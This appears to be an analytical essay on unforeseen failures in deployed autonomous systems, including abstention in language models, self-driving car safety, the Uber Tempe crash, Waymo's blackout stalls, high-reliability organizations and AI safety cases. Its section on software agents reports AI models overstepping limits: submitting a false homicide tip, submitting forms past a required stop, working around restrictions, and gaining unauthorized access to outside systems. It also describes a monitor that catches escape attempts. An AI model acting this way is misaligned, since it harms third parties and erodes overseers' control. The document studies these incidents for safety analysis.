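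The idea itself is also problematic because Qwen3-14B wrote the questions, so it could represent both fields and a connection between them. At most, it could not answer the questions. A certificate that correctly names the missing concepts describes a known unknown, which could still be useful because a search engine could use the suggested query. But under the axioms of unawareness, nobody can know which particular possibility they are unaware of, so nobody could honestly name it in a certificate.

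### Doubting the answer and doubting the question

Abstaining because an answer is uncertain is different from noticing that the question depends on something nobody has mentioned. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. If a model assumes that the dog weighs 10 kilograms and answers 50 milligrams, its multiplication is correct, and it may be entirely confident in the result. If it makes the same assumption each time, it also passes the consistency check that caught most of the wrong answers on SimpleQA. A penalty for wrong answers does not help either, unless the model accounts for the missing weight when it estimates its chance of being right.

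By contrast, a question about a birthday has nothing wrong with it, and the model only has to express the uncertainty already present in its probabilities. Better calibration and scoring should therefore help much more with birthdays than with the dog.

When Kirichenko and colleagues added prompt instructions describing the situations in which a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. This suggests that the models could often detect a missing detail or a false premise when directed to look for one.

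The instructions and tests cover kinds of flaw that the researchers already had in mind. Someone must recognize what is wrong with a question before labelling it unanswerable. In December 2019, a question about which known virus was causing a COVID-19 patient's pneumonia would have been labelled answerable.

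## Failures of deployed vehicles and software agents

Carmakers have a standard for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although no part has broken. For example, a camera can work exactly as its maker specified and still miss a pale trailer against a bright sky. Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous:

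| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crosswalk by day | Low sun that blinds the forward camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking vehicle that the car happens to avoid | A mix of conditions that nobody has tried and the car mishandles |

"Known" here means known to the engineers. They may know about a scenario that the system's model cannot represent, as with the leaves in the stream sample.

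Testing is meant to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers drive on public roads, simulate random combinations of weather and traffic, and study other companies' accidents. When they find a hazardous scenario, they change the design or forbid the vehicle to operate in those conditions. At the end they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios they never found. This is the hard part, because nobody can count those scenarios, and every change to the design may add more.

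### Miles driven and surprises left

The most obvious evidence is a long record of safe driving. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, worked out how long the record would have to be. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when

m = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to support the same claim about injuries.

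Fleets can now drive these distances. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles by mid-2025. But the company chose the cities, and the miles come from many versions of the software. Strictly speaking, any update that changes how the car drives restarts the count.

Philip Koopman, who studies vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that finding and fixing surprises may barely improve safety if most of them are very rare. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and meets 100 dangerous surprises, and engineers fix the cause of every one. If there are ten equally common kinds of surprise, the fleet has almost certainly met them all, and the fixes remove the danger. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the fleet has met about 100 of them, and the fixes remove about a thousandth of the danger.

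The two cases have the same mileage and number of surprises, but their Good-Turing estimates differ because the estimate depends on how often each kind of surprise repeats. In the first case, every kind has probably turned up several times, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is close to zero. In the second, nearly every surprise is of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is close to 100%. A developer who publishes only miles and crashes therefore omits the figure most directly relevant to the unknown hazardous scenarios.

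### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reconstructed the software's last seconds in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object was going. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.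 Each time an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
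| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car swerve or brake violently. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, and in that situation it was designed only to slow gradually and sound a warning. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

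By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits from 45 miles per hour, its speed before it began to slow. It would therefore have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The investigators wrote that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), qualifies this. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only from the pedestrian's movement, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. It never gave that label to the woman the car hit. The system's model could therefore represent the situation, but only if every earlier step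 worked correctly.

Uber knew about this danger. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered them. Uber relied on the operator to handle the danger, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing it.

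The label "other" meant "unknown object", so for part of those five seconds the software was dealing with a known unknown. The repeated changes of label were a further sign that it could not classify the object reliably. But the design made the most optimistic assumption available, that an unidentified object in the road would stay where it was, so detecting that the object was unfamiliar did not help.

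Uber's earlier record gave little warning. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, but by RAND's method, even 50,000 trips without a death would show only that deaths were probably rarer than one in 17,000 trips. The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped them in eight, and a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped car in two. The remaining two were each the only one of their kind. A test car struck a bent bollard in one, and an operator swerved into a parked car in the other. With the incidents grouped this way, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one would be of a new kind was 2/37, or about 5%, but it did not measure how severe a new kind might be.

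### A power cut and too many questions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and added to the traffic jams. Waymo says its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm the choice. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting too long for an answer.

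The designers had anticipated dark traffic lights, and the software could represent them. When in doubt, the car asked for help, as a system should when it meets a known unknown. But the designers seem not to have prepared for the whole fleet being in doubt at once. If cars send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer only 20, 100 requests will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will stand at its junction for five minutes. Waymo said that it had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

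Outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's engineers overlooked the possibility of a citywide blackout or considered it and underestimated it. Either way, the case illustrates a risk of abstention, which most methods for handling unfamiliar inputs rely on. Researchers usually measure the burden of each request for help separately, as if someone were always free to answer.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) discuss AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. They distinguish systems that a person merely supervises from systems that must wait for a person's approval. Uber's car was supervised, but the supervisor's attention lapsed. Waymo's cars relied partly on approvals, which came too late. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI needs human judgement because it can face situations its designers did not model. They also acknowledge that stress and information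 overload make human judgement worse in a crisis, such as a blackout, when demand for it is highest.

### A false tip and other actions by software agents

The same two questions apply to AI agents, which act on websites and computers instead of roads. In October 2026, Anthropic described several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told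 them in October.

The situation is unlikely to have been missing from the model, because a current language model can explain, when asked, what a tip line is for and why a false report does harm. That ability does not show whether Claude took any of this into account during the task.

The designers' list of forbidden acts had a gap. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or use accounts, type in personal details or send anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, in which case the list covered it and the model misjudged it. Either way, a list of forbidden acts can't be complete, just as a list of reasons why a car won't start can't be. Designers can add form submissions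 to it, but the next incident will involve something else.

In a second case, Claude should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. If the task included that limit, as Fortune's wording suggests, both the model and the list included the situation. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Restrictions exist because somebody foresaw a need for them, so by Anthropic's description most of these incidents were not unknown unknowns in Dietterich's sense. They were not clearly high-confidence errors either, since an agent can exceed a limit without making a false prediction.

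Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different pattern in four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Everyone involved could conceive of a live connection, but the people running the tests had the facts wrong. The closest match in this field's terms is a confident error, though here people made the error and passed it on to the model as an instruction.

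### How incidents get into the record

The record of incidents is too uneven to support a count by type. Anthropic found the first three security cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth case in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as severe. This is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but the first pass would have missed any harmful action that left no signs of internet access, and the reviewer was from the same family of models as those under review.

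A search for one kind of failure can easily miss another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment and alerts a person. The classifier also stops agents that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police didn't need to break out or gain unexpected access, because its assignment was to visit web pages.

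Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail as a result. The reasons are good, but outsiders have to take the company's word that the real-world impact was minimal. The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search.

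Official investigations are better, but they also depend on the company being investigated. Staff from Uber and Volvo sat on the NTSB group that studied the Tempe software, and Uber supplied the data and ran the simulation that tested its repairs. Uber reported that its new software would have labelled the woman correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent, so this result is weak evidence about whether the software would prevent a different one.

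Hindsight distorts judgements of what designers missed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended judge that ending to have been more likely than people who don't know. Once a jaywalker or a web form has caused trouble, it looks like something designers should obviously have listed. Uber's training already covered jaywalkers before the Tempe crash, so the evidence in that case doesn't depend on hindsight. Nothing comparable is public about the police form, so it would be unfair to conclude that any competent designer would have ruled it out.

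### Organizations that expect surprises

In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich argues that if no list is complete, the people around a system have to be good at noticing what the list leaves out. He draws on work by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where mistakes can be disastrous but accidents are rare.

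Such organizations are preoccupied with failure. They assume that their system can fail in ways nobody has yet observed, and they treat every anomaly or near miss as a symptom of a possible underlying problem. They distrust simple explanations, monitor operations closely, and practise recovering from errors by improvising. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

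Dietterich gives near misses a definition that a computer could in principle apply. Let U(s) be the value of a state s. A near miss has occurred if a small change to an earlier state or action would have led to a state s′ with

U(s′) ≪ U(s)

where ≪ means "is far less than". By this definition, some of the Uber operators' encounters with jaywalkers were probably near misses, since a slightly later reaction could have killed someone. Uber even had a tablet in the car on which operators could tag unusual events. An organization preoccupied with failure would have asked why the software needed rescuing. The NTSB found that Uber had no corporate safety plan and assessed risks only sporadically.

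In a 2021 talk, Dietterich graded AI systems, and teams of people and AI, on what such an organization has to do:

| Task | AI alone | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the situation | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a solution | F | D |

Adding people lowered the first two grades, mainly because of bad interfaces and poor communication. In one of his examples, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's system mistook a returning British jet for an incoming missile. A new crew, with unfamiliar equipment and a broken radio link, trusted the system and fired, killing two people.

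The F for improvising is out of date. Today's agents improvise readily, as in Anthropic's "persistence" cases. But aircraft carrier crews combine improvising with other habits, such as reporting the problem and handing the decision to the right person. An agent that works around an obstacle without telling anyone is improvising without those other habits.

The evidence that these practices prevent accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. LaPorte and his colleagues chose organizations that already had good records and had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the practices produced those records or whether something else did, such as large budgets or stable technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Dietterich also cites, argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems however well people manage them. In 1993, Scott Sagan tested the two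 views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses that the organizations had often failed to learn from, and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's view better.

The patient safety movement took up the same ideas, and hospitals have measured some of the results. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101 hospitals in Ontario did the same, a change that could easily have been due to chance. The usual explanation is that staff in Ontario often ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if any failure can be blamed on not applying it properly. Checklists are also a defence against known hazards.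 Letting any member of the surgical team halt an operation is more relevant to unknown ones, but these studies did not measure its effect separately.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI "unless we can ensure that the human organization is highly reliable". This condition is very demanding because an organization proves its reliability through a long record, and the rarer the failures, the longer the record must be, as with a fleet of test cars. A regulator could more easily check whether a developer records near misses and makes changes in response.

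### Safety arguments and doubts that nobody has listed

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover harm that people cause deliberately, or milder faults such as flattering the user. A successor report in February 2026 rated the risk low but not negligible, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A narrow scope makes such an argument possible to check, but it also means that a false murder tip is not evidence for or against the 2025 conclusion.

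Within its scope, a safety case is only as good as the search for objections to it. Safety engineers call an objection that would undermine the argument a *defeater*. Assurance 2.0, a current method, aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means being sure that no further doubt would change the decision. Its users can answer every defeater on their list, but there may be others they have not thought of.

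Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, add two devices for this. The person who decides on deployment keeps a register of what they do not understand about the system and the argument, and notes whether it matters. They also record any unease about the case, even if they can't say what is wrong, as a prompt to look for defeaters. The register lists known unknowns. The note of unease is more unusual because it records a suspicion that something is missing before anyone can name it. The logical models of unawareness allow for this state of mind.

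Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case can look coherent although nobody involved understands it, because developers work under time pressure and AI now writes some of the documents. They therefore want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, and revise it. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and found that the method changed the system's design as well as the argument. But they played the roles themselves, and they have not yet given their tests of understanding to a real decision-maker. There is also no evidence yet on whether unease leads to real defeaters more often than to false alarms, and executives with different temperaments could record very different feelings about the same case.

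Another approach is to prepare for the argument to be wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even if safeguards stopped each threat with 99% reliability, the chance that at least one of 100 independent threats would get through is 63%. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, what would trigger each response and what resources they would commit. The authority that runs the registry could then look for gaps and conflicting plans.

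The case for the registry rests on analogies with nuclear safety and pandemic planning, and nobody has tried one for AI. It would also include only scenarios that somebody had imagined. Still, a response can be useful well beyond the scenario it was written for. A working way to reach the other companies, or to shut down a service quickly, can help even if nobody predicted the cause of the emergency, but a plan written for one kind of attack may be useless against any other.

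Anthropic responded to its own incidents in October with a general precaution. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents false tips to the police and anything else an agent might have done on a live website during those tests. But the company cannot observe how its models behave on the real internet until it restores access, and its customers' agents are using the internet in the meantime.
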